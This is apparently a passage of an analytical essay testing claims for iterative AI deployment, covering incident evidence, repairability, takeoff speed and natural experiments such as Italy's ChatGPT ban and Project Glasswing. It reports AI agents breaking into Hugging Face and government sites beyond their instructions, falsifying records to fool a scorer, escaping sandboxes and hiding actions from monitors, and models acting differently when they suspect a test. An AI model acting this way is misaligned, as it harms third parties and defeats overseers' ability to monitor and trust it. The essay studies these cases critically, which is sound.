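Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that on 25 September OpenAI disclosed it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one, an agent reposted public information elsewhere on the internet. The incidents did not appear to have exposed any non-public information. They show that the problem was wider than one difficult test, but they are weak evidence of recurrence because OpenAI was still working on its fixes when they happened.

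Three days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

Before it resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that the agents reached the internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. The exercise shows that the environments still had serious gaps more than two months after the attack, though it was not another case of a model exceeding its authority, because these agents were following instructions. OpenAI fixed the gaps they found and said that agents could not trivially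 use any of the routes to the internet while hiding from its monitors.

Outsiders have had little chance to check such fixes. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned changes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had also found several new weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to assess whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the root causes of an incident, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Without such checks, observers may not learn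 that a fix has failed until the problem recurs.

### Different models, mostly in testing

The learning claim requires lessons from one model to carry over to the next. The later incidents can therefore still count against it, even though OpenAI could reply that they involved different models and so do not show that it failed to fix the earlier problems.

A better reply is that these failures mostly happened in training or testing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, points out that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. We therefore can't infer from these incidents how often OpenAI's released products exceed their authority, though the hundredfold reduction suggests that they do it much less often.

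However, a proponent who uses this reply gives up some of the evidence for release. The behaviour first appeared in a training run, and OpenAI could later measure its growth by reviewing the agents' recorded reasoning. Discovering this class of failure mainly required examining records OpenAI already had, and did not require a public release, so the episode does not support the prediction that real use reveals what testing misses.

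Testing can also harm outsiders. As part of a review that began after the July attack, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. A company whose systems are broken into by an agent is affected in much the same way whether the agent came from a product or a test.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that OpenAI learned something. It tested for the failure, found it and gave up a release planned for the following month. A company that had learned nothing would probably have skipped the test or released the model anyway. But about two and a half months after the attack, the newest model still had the problem, even though OpenAI had stepped up its training against it. OpenAI had become better at detecting the failure but could not yet reliably prevent it, and detection is enough only as long as the company is willing to keep shelving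 models.

OpenAI could test whether lessons carry over by running ExploitGym on every new model with and without the product safeguards and publishing how much the safeguards reduce attacks. The lessons would be carrying over if the reduction stayed near OpenAI's hundredfold figure, but not if it fell to thirtyfold and then to tenfold as models became more capable. Another unauthorised break-in at an outside organisation by a model trained after October 2026 would be strong evidence against the learning claim. A year of heavier use without a break-in would be good evidence for the claim, provided somebody would have noticed one.

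### When failures are hidden

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that iteration fails in the cases that matter most. Companies already find and fix faults without encouragement from safety researchers, because customers complain. If that were enough to make powerful AI safe, Wentworth thinks, we would probably be fine anyway. He therefore wants researchers to concentrate on the cases where it is not enough, the most basic being a problem that nobody can see. He especially criticizes training models on human ratings. Raters reward answers that look good to them, so this training can remove the faults they notice and make the others harder to find.

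Critics reply that iteration can partly work. Training on ratings may fix some problems while hiding others, and if AI is only moderately hard to make safe, fixing some might be enough. Wentworth accepts this is possible but thinks such cases are rare. Nobody can yet measure how rare they are, but a developer can at least estimate how many failures its own monitoring misses.

A related objection is that lessons will stop carrying over at some point. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives the view of one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticises OpenAI for "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". The author argues that if an experiment might kill everyone, we can refuse to run it and reason from what we already know. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, because "just" leaves some room for theory.

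The MIRI author is more persuasive when citing OpenAI's earlier statements. In 2023 the company wrote that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, and that its alignment techniques would therefore not scale to superintelligence. In 2015 Altman doubted that precautions such as keeping AI on computers without a network connection would prevent anything except accidental errors. The escapes of 2026 give his doubt some support. If both statements are right, a developer could have a long record of successful fixes and still get little warning before its methods stop working.

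A falling rate of misbehaviour can also mislead. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* imagines researchers who change how they train a model and then notice fewer deceptive acts. The model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving the researchers or at judging when they would catch it. The essay compares this to Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while many rival cyclists failed drug tests, until investigators found that he had doped throughout his career.

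Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that a new training method had cut the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's model o3. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and this awareness made them misbehave less. The researchers could not rule out that the awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

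The agents in the Hugging Face attack also tried to alter the record of what they had done, because they expected an automated scorer to read it. Wijk and colleagues found at least one successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all of them small in scale. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use, and it found little evidence that agents had tried to fool human reviewers.

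The agents were at least open about the deception in their chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, which is a concern because the company now relies heavily on such monitoring. One of the three outside investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

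The suspicion that failures are being concealed can itself become unfalsifiable unless critics say where those failures should turn up. A developer could test its monitoring, for example, by planting known violations among its models' records and counting how many are caught.

Suppose monitoring finds 80 real violations per million tasks one year and 40 the next. If it caught 80% of planted violations in the first year but only 40% in the second, the true rate was probably about 100 per million in both years, and the models had not improved. If it caught 80% in both years, the true rate fell from 100 to 50. The same method keeps a developer from being judged worse when it reports more failures only because its monitoring has improved. Planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones, so recording how often outsiders notice a failure first, as Hugging Face did, would also help.

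### Which harms could nobody put right?

The repairability claim also covers damage outside the model. After the July attack, OpenAI could quarantine the model, and Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials and rebuild its servers. But the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. The companies can delete the copies they know about, but they can't be sure that nobody else kept one.

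Some harms to users and third parties are clearly permanent, such as a death or the spread of someone's medical records or intimate images. Others, such as losses to fraud, are harder to classify, because a bank can refund the stolen money but many victims never get a refund. Observers should therefore count what victims actually recovered. They should also count harms to third parties separately, because someone who signs up for a chatbot has accepted some risk, while Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

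A single permanent harm, such as one death, can't be enough to refute the claim, because a product with hundreds of millions of users will probably play a part in some deaths, as cars do. At the other extreme, *AI Safety*, a philosophy paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, defines a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. That definition may suit the paper's argument, but a test of repairability that used it couldn't refute the claim until a single event had killed at least 10,000 people.

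A lower threshold would be more useful. A proponent could agree in advance that the claim fails for systems of a given capability if one of them directly causes, say, 100 deaths in a single event. For smaller permanent harms, the claim should lose support if the number of such harms per million users keeps rising over two or three generations of models despite the developer's fixes. These figures are suggestions, and a developer could choose its own before a release.

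The July attack doesn't refute the claim by this standard. The known damage was to computer systems and data, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. But the harm was limited partly by luck. The agents gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems and did little damage with it largely because they were looking for ways to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

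Cappelen and colleagues also raise the possibility that fixing small failures makes the eventual large one worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so refusing would be kinder. Similarly, if a serious AI failure is certain and a safety measure postpones it until AI is more powerful, the measure may do more harm than good. They present this as a puzzle and ask people who favour safety measures to say which premise they reject.

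A proponent of iterative deployment can reject the premise that a serious failure is certain. If developers learn quickly enough, each fix might make such a failure less likely ever to happen. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety would have to improve faster than danger grows and eventually come close to perfection, which they think is unlikely because people and institutions are fallible. They also consider the reply that a worse first failure would teach people more, as a broken ankle might make a climber more careful than a bruise would. This reply also assumes that people learn from failures, but it should trouble proponents of early release, who hope to learn from small ones.

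Observers should measure the severity of failures as well as their number. If each generation's fixes halve the number of failures, but the average failure does three times as much harm, total harm grows by half with every generation. The developer would be learning, but the repairability claim would still be getting weaker. The September incident did far less harm than the July attack, as a proponent would hope, but two incidents are too few to establish a trend.

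## What would show that early release makes the change less gradual?

Proponents expect early release to keep people from facing a sudden change. Critics argue that each release also attracts investment and competitors, which bring powerful systems sooner. Both could be right, because "gradual" can mean that each step is small or that the whole change is slow.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has to improve by 12 units to become very powerful. Developers working in private might take 12 years and release their results in three steps of four units each. Developers who release early might take 12 steps of one unit each but finish in four years, which is three times as fast. A school that needs a year to adapt to each unit would finish adapting to each of the private developers' releases just as the next one arrived. With early release, it would fall two units further behind every year.

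### How a release could speed up development

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, calls ChatGPT a "starting gun" for attention and spending. He also points out that rivals can learn from a released model by copying its outputs or working out how its makers built it. A developer that releases every model as soon as it is ready also sets a precedent, and others may get into the same habit. Developers and investors also react to who seems to be ahead, and Mowshowitz finds it bizarre how much depended on the exact timing of r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

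A developer can limit some of these effects. For example, OpenAI hid the written reasoning of its o1-preview model from users, partly to make copying harder. But a developer can't launch a popular product without investors and competitors noticing.

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. Nobody knows how much they would have planned to spend if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

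### Taken literally, the argument favours a slower pace

The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, pointed out that OpenAI's reasons for gradual release do not support developing AI as fast as possible. A company that wanted society to adjust to each system would release one, wait until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned everything they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI instead launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within a few months. Alexander thought nobody could claim that society had even partly adapted to any of them. He considered OpenAI gradualist only in that it did not do years of research in secret and then release it all at once.

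He also described how a harmless chatbot can do harm by "burning timeline", or using up the time left before AI becomes dangerous. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would give researchers eight years to learn how to control it instead of twenty. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, and other companies were also making progress, so we can't blame OpenAI for all twelve lost years.

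His waiting rule is too strict, since society has arguably not fully adapted to the car. But the objection works just as well with a weaker rule. A developer could wait until most schools had some reliable way to assess students' own work, or until most banks could resist the previous voice-cloning tool. If the time between releases does not depend on conditions like these, small steps don't guarantee that anyone has time to adapt.

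### The reply that delay makes the jump larger

Alexander tried to reconstruct the longer argument behind OpenAI's position, and his version is better than the one the company published. He reasons on OpenAI's behalf that a year just before AI becomes dangerous is worth more than a year now. Alignment researchers in the 1970s could have learned nothing useful from industrial robot arms, and researchers in 2023 could study why chatbots say offensive things but not how to stop an AI from inventing weapons. It could therefore make sense to give up several early years for one late year.

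Moving fast early might give developers an extra year late in development in three ways. Responsible developers could build up a lead and use it for safety work when the danger is close. A frightening but limited accident might come early enough for governments to respond. And if developers quickly made all the easy discoveries and used all the available chips, later progress would have to wait for new computers, which take time to build.

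The last of these is the overhang argument, which *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* develops at length. Takeoff is the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The essay lists several things that could suddenly increase the computing power available to developers, including better chip technology, a rush of capital, and a moratorium on large training runs.

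Suppose the supply of chips doubles every year whatever AI developers do. If developers stop increasing the size of their training runs for three years, their next run can be eight times as large as the last. Without the pause, they would have reached that size in three steps, doubling the size of their runs each year. In this case the reply is right that delay turns several small steps into one large jump.

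Now suppose the chip supply doubles each year only because customers pay for AI products, and would otherwise grow by 30% a year. After a three-year halt, the next run could be only about 2.2 times as large as the last. During the boom, an increase almost that large took one year. The reply therefore depends on how much of the chip supply was paid for by revenue from early release, which its proponents would need to estimate.

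Another difficulty is that unspent money can also add to the overhang. If very powerful AI had arrived in 2023, companies would have been spending far less on chips than they could afford, so they could have scaled up quickly afterwards. The essay calls it plausible that the overhang is lower now than it will be later, but acknowledges that other safety gains might outweigh those of a slow takeoff.

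Alexander doubted that moving fast early would leave more useful time later. OpenAI's rivals had produced comparable language models within months of its own, so OpenAI kept losing the lead it was supposed to save for later. Most alignment researchers he had talked to were already fully occupied with existing systems. The plan also required companies that were racing now to become careful later, when their products would be most valuable.

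On this last point, events in 2026 supported the reply more than Alexander expected. OpenAI said that its September pause in training came at a "real competitive cost". Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. But these delays have so far amounted to weeks. Even if only a tenth of the twelve-year shift on Metaculus was real and due to early release, that would be more than a year.

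Early research also may not have used up the easy discoveries. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that simple ideas in this field have often gone unnoticed for years. He thinks AI-driven research could produce many fundamental advances in training in quick succession "as soon as 2027". If he is right, years of fast research have still left plenty for an AI to find quickly, which the overhang argument said speed would prevent.

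### Is building more computing capacity consistent with this?

A company that worries about an overhang can build data centres without contradicting itself, as long as it uses each new chip when it arrives.

However, chips that serve customers are only partly used up, because a developer that discovered a much better training method could move many of them to training a new model or running thousands of copies of an AI researcher. A large product business could therefore create an overhang. If a company took chips away from customers to make its largest training run ten times larger, that would be a clear sign of this.

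More capacity also tends to mean faster progress. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that progress in AI comes mainly from increasing computing power, and that better algorithms also tend to come from those with access to it. Alexander's version of the overhang argument assumed that computing power would grow "slowly and conspicuously", so that a shortage of chips would slow progress. A 77% rise in spending in one year is conspicuous, but it is too fast to fit that assumption.

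Building more capacity fits the aim of leaving no chips idle, but it works against the aim of a slow takeoff unless something limits how developers use it. OpenAI suggested such a limit in 2023, when it said the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to slow the growth of the computing power they used to create new models. Unless an agreement like that makes the two aims compatible, a proponent who cites the danger of spare chips to justify early release must also account for how the new chips affect the pace of takeoff.

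### How large are the steps between public releases?

If early release makes change more gradual, each new public system should be only a little more capable than the best one before it. To test this, observers need to choose a scale before seeing the results, because the same series of models can look smooth on one measure and jumpy on another.

OpenAI's own figures show how much the choice matters. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model's predictions are on text it has not seen before, so lower is better. In November 2026, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the logarithm of perplexity for a series of OpenAI models and proposed that other developers publish theirs.

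GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, before a "huge leap" to GPT-6.2. OpenAI released several models during that leap, so it is better evidence of a faster pace than of one large step.

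Models still improved during the flat years. In METR's January 2026 figures, GPT-4 could complete tasks of about 3.5 minutes half the time and GPT-5 tasks of about 214 minutes, roughly a 60-fold increase. Mowshowitz explains that OpenAI's progress in this period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Perplexity does not measure most of this progress. The score also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens, and OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

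A model's abilities can also change suddenly while its score changes smoothly. OpenAI saw what it calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below a score of 0.8, and Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand that they would appear there. He expects more new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. Equal changes in the score could therefore require very different amounts of preparation.

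A better test would measure the abilities that people have to prepare for. Before each release, a developer could publish how often the new model and the best earlier public model succeed at a fixed set of simulated attacks on company networks. If success rates regularly jumped from below 10% to above 50% in one release, early release would not be keeping the steps small for defenders, even if releases were frequent. Repeated rises of five or ten percentage points would support the claim that early release makes the change more gradual, at least for that ability.

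### How fast is progress overall?

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single capabilities index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. On this index, progress sped up once and then held roughly steady.

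METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, also shows acceleration. Time horizons doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards, less than half the doubling time for the whole period since 2019. In March METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, so over two years it would lengthen an 89-day doubling time by only about four days. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which is a more serious problem for tracking the pace now because the best models reached that limit in spring 2026.

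The acceleration objection predicts faster progress, so these figures count somewhat against the gradualness claim. However, they don't prove that ChatGPT caused the speed-up. The speed-up in Epoch AI's index came about 17 months after ChatGPT's launch, which is a plausible delay if the launch brought in money that paid for chips to train better models. But reasoning models also reached the public in 2024, and they might have raised the rate of progress without an investment boom.

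OpenAI's interest in large amounts of computing power also predates ChatGPT; Pachocki dates it to around 2017, when several research projects kept improving as the company scaled them up. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its perplexity scores during 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to AI doing some of the research. These accounts don't establish how much of that investment ChatGPT's success paid for. And since rivals had similar language models within months, one of them might have started the boom if OpenAI had waited.

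The two sides could still agree on how the pace of progress should change under certain conditions. If release speeds up development mainly by attracting money, progress should slow when investment falls, even if developers keep releasing models. If progress continued at the same rate through a two-year fall in investment, the objection that release accelerates development would be weaker.

### How far ahead are the unreleased models?

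Early release is supposed to prevent a sudden unveiling, so the gap between a developer's best internal model and the best public one should stay small, whether measured in months or in capability. GPT-4 was released about seven months after it finished training. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every seven months, a delay that long means the best public models can handle tasks half as long as the best internal ones can. If it doubles every four months, the same delay means a difference of about 3.4 times. A developer can release each model as promptly as before while the public falls further behind in capability.

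Several cases from 2026 show that a gap remains between the capabilities AI companies have developed and those the public can use. OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release. Mowshowitz notes that the perplexity figures include an internal model that is a further step ahead of GPT-6.2.

A more vivid example comes from mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year. According to Pachocki, after the company upgraded a model with a score of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a single thread on the company's internal Slack. The public sometimes learned of such advances many at a time. In October The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths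 papers written by a model it has not released*). Mathematicians could read the results but had no chance to get used to the system that produced them, which looks more like an unveiling than a gradual introduction.

A growing gap between a developer's internal and public models doesn't count against the gradualness claim if the developer has stopped releasing models early, perhaps for a good reason such as safety. But the claim is then of little use for the models that matter most, because early release can't smooth the arrival of a model that is withheld. Stronger evidence against the claim would be a gap that grew even though developers kept releasing models early, because revenue from the public models was paying for faster work inside the company.

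An internal model can also speed up development without being released, by helping to build its successor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. This rule addresses the speedup more directly than delaying public release would. Delaying training does too, because it holds back the internal and public models together, while delaying only the release leaves the public further behind.

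Developers could make the gap measurable by publishing the scores of their best internal and best public models every three months. OpenAI's perplexity figures are a start, although Mowshowitz's caveats also apply to them, especially when comparing different companies. A capability gap that doubled over two years of frequent releases would be good evidence against the gradualness claim.

### Did the strategy change when Altman's forecast did?

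In February 2026 Altman told an audience at Express Adda, an interview event in India, "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, which quotes the interview video, reports that he found this "stressful and anxiety-inducing". He also said that OpenAI's internal use of its technology was speeding up its work, and hinted that it had models beyond those it had released.

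His view had been changing for some time. Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s Reddit AMA* quotes him as saying in early 2025 that a fast takeoff was "more plausible than I thought a couple of years ago". A couple of years earlier, OpenAI had published its main statement of the iterative deployment argument, which said that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe.

The remark counts especially against the overhang reply, which had led many of OpenAI's leaders in 2023 to expect a slower takeoff if AGI came soon. Altman now thinks AGI is "pretty close" and that the takeoff will be faster than he expected. If he is right, AGI will arrive soon without the slow takeoff that was supposed to justify the short wait. This is only modest evidence against the reply, because the remark is a forecast, and a later start might have led to an even faster takeoff. Altman also benefits when investors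 believe his company is close to a breakthrough, although he had the same incentive in 2023.

A proponent could use a forecast of faster takeoff to defend releasing either more or less. People would have less time to prepare, so they might need to see the technology sooner, but lessons from today's systems might also go out of date sooner. This is why it matters what OpenAI did after Altman changed his forecast.

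Altman's argument for iterative deployment changed little at first. Two months after the interview in India, he still said that people need time with each new level of capability, although he now expected society to have less of it.

The larger change came after the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI tied the pace of development to its safeguards in August, and in September Pachocki wrote that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. His reasons included the prospect of AI improving itself and the growing difficulty of monitoring models through their written reasoning, so the forecast also played a part. Altman backed slowing down that month too, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted it would have a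 downside. The timing suggests that a serious failure influenced the company more than his change of forecast had.

In 2023, OpenAI said that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, partly to give society time to adapt. The pauses of 2026 are therefore consistent with its original plan, though OpenAI did not explain in that plan how to recognise a critical moment.

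By November, OpenAI was proposing something closer to a rule. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position" for him. He went further in an interview described in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, saying it would be "very bad" if companies and the world treated the next four years like the last four, which began with the launch of ChatGPT.

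This is a real change in how fast OpenAI thinks developers should go, and brings the company closer to Alexander's objection. But OpenAI's proposed criteria for passing the first threshold focus on whether developers can monitor their models. A model could meet those criteria while schools, courts and hospitals were still struggling with the previous model.

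## How could the effect of early release be separated from other causes?

Suppose hospitals become much harder to hack in the two years after a new AI model comes out. A proponent of early release could credit the release, because it gave hospital staff time to get used to what the model could do. But the hospitals might also have received more money for security, or been alarmed by an attack that had nothing to do with AI. We can't tell which of these made the difference just by comparing hospitals before and after the release.

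Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Weekly posts fell by a third, from about 60,000 before ChatGPT's launch to about 40,000 six months later, but posting had been declining since 2016. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the site with similar ones that ChatGPT should have affected less, and estimated a fall of about 25%.

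It is much harder to find a comparison for society as a whole, because nobody can observe a world in which OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT. Other companies also released chatbots soon afterwards. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) counts only the roughly ten weeks from ChatGPT's launch to early February 2023 as a "clean period", when it was the only major public chatbot. Experience also spreads between countries. An education minister in a country without ChatGPT can read about its effects on American schools and write rules in response.

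### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023, and the service returned about four weeks later. Economists used the ban for a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change in one place with the change in similar places over the same period. If programmers' output fell by 10% in Italy and 4% in France, they would attribute a fall of six percentage points to the ban. This assumes that, without the ban, output would have changed by the same percentage in both countries.

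Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after it, and found no overall effect on output. Less experienced programmers did slightly more work without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their changes. The paper replaced an earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which had emphasised a brief drop in software releases.

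Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the ban and the four weeks after it. Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban, and by about 15% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently. Bonabi and colleagues argue that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied too few days to see the full effect. But their own overall result was similar for the first week of the ban alone, so the length of the study can't fully explain why the findings differ. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and defined beginners and experts differently, and it isn't clear how much this matters.

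Some Italians also got round the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in searches for VPNs, services that can make a user appear to be in another country. Both studies may therefore underestimate ChatGPT's effect on the people who lost access to it.

Even if the two teams agreed, their results would be weak evidence about the effect of early release. Italians had already had four months to try ChatGPT, and the ban could not undo what they had learned. The ban's four weeks were also too short for a school or a court to change how it works. Both teams measured how losing a tool affected programmers, which is different from what a society gains by getting the tool early.

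### Countries and websites without access

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues looked for places that had never had ChatGPT. They compared Stack Overflow with its Russian-language version and with a Chinese programming site, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. They also used two mathematics sites, because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Relative to these four sites, posting on Stack Overflow was 15% lower on average over the first six months, and the gap had grown to about 25% by the end of April 2023.

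The comparison ends in May 2023 because by then better models were reaching Russia and China, and models were improving at mathematics, so the four sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI. This natural experiment on chatbot access lasted about six months, and many institutions take longer than that to respond.

Blocking ChatGPT in a country may not keep people there from using it. Bao and colleagues trained a program to recognise ChatGPT's style, such as its frequent use of the word "delve", in the summaries of scientific papers. They estimated that scientists had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of new papers by August 2023, and that use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI blocks it. Most of the papers from blocked countries came from China, where many scientists want help with their English, which could explain the difference. But use was also higher in blocked countries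 when Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language.

If programmers evaded the block as often as scientists did, ChatGPT's true effect on Stack Overflow was larger than the estimate. Evasion is a more serious problem for testing the adaptation claim, because teachers in blocked and unblocked countries might have been using the same chatbot. If their schools were equally prepared for AI, a critic could not conclude that release had made no difference.

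A company can make the effect of early release easier to isolate by launching a product in some places before others. The petition site Change.org gave an AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared petitions across these countries and found that the tool changed how people wrote them but not how well they did. Similarly, early release could lead a bank to write more AI policies without making it any harder to fool.

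All these studies measure use or output, such as code, posts, papers and petitions, but not preparedness, meaning how well people or institutions could cope with a more capable system when it arrives.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

The closest thing to a measure of preparedness comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 50 organisations for defensive work through Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 large American Glasswing members with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. It counts the software flaws that became public in each firm's products from October 2025 to September 2026.

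Once the Glasswing firms had access, they disclosed about 120% more flaws relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 more per firm each month. They took about as long as before to fix flaws that outsiders reported. Mosk also tested for an effect as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found none, which suggests that the two groups' disclosure rates were not already diverging.

The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. Mosk takes this as a sign that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. However, much of the fall could come from firms disclosing more flaws. If a firm discloses 120% more flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share falls from 1.4% to about 0.6% without anyone being safer. In his comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, the number of exploited flaws did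 not change. So the study provides good evidence of more repairs and no sign of extra attacks, but it has not yet found the reduction in harm that adaptation requires. That reduction may come later, if attackers get equally strong models and find that the flaws are gone.

The Chinese firms are also an imperfect comparison. They are smaller, follow stricter disclosure rules, and lacked access to Anthropic's ordinary models as well as to Mythos Preview. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, disclosures rose by only about 40%, and that estimate is less certain. But that comparison has to stop in May, because some of those firms may have joined the programme in June. The increase relative to the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months, at about 27% and 68%, so the shorter period probably explains much of the difference between the two comparisons.

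Some of the benefits also spread to firms outside the programme. After the launch, independent researchers who had searched only the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic allowed members to share their findings with outsiders. When firms without access also benefit, comparing them with firms that have access understates the effect of access.

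### What defenders did with the extra time

In the first weeks, defenders found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Anthropic also searched open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts 1,596 reported flaws and 97 confirmed patches in total.

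The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that defenders had patched so few flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Anthropic said it was early in the 90 days maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, but acknowledged that the low number also reflected "a genuine problem". Mosk's later figures are somewhat reassuring about large companies, but they cover only flaws that had been fixed and disclosed, and they don't show whether customers installed the patches. A published patch can also help attackers exploit systems where it hasn't been installed. Jim Reavis, who runs the Cloud Security Alliance, says in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that each patch gives attackers "a complete blueprint" for exploiting the flaw it repairs.

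To judge whether restricting Mythos Preview was wise, we would like to compare it with an equally capable model that anyone could use. There isn't one in Mosk's data, but several models came fairly close. ExploitBench, a test of how well models turn flaws into working attacks, gives these scores:

| Model | Who could use it | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Organisations that Anthropic chose | 57.2 |
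| GPT-5.5 | The public, with limits on risky cyber uses, and vetted professionals with fewer limits | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public, with limits on risky cyber uses, and vetted professionals with fewer limits | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone who downloads it | 21.4 |

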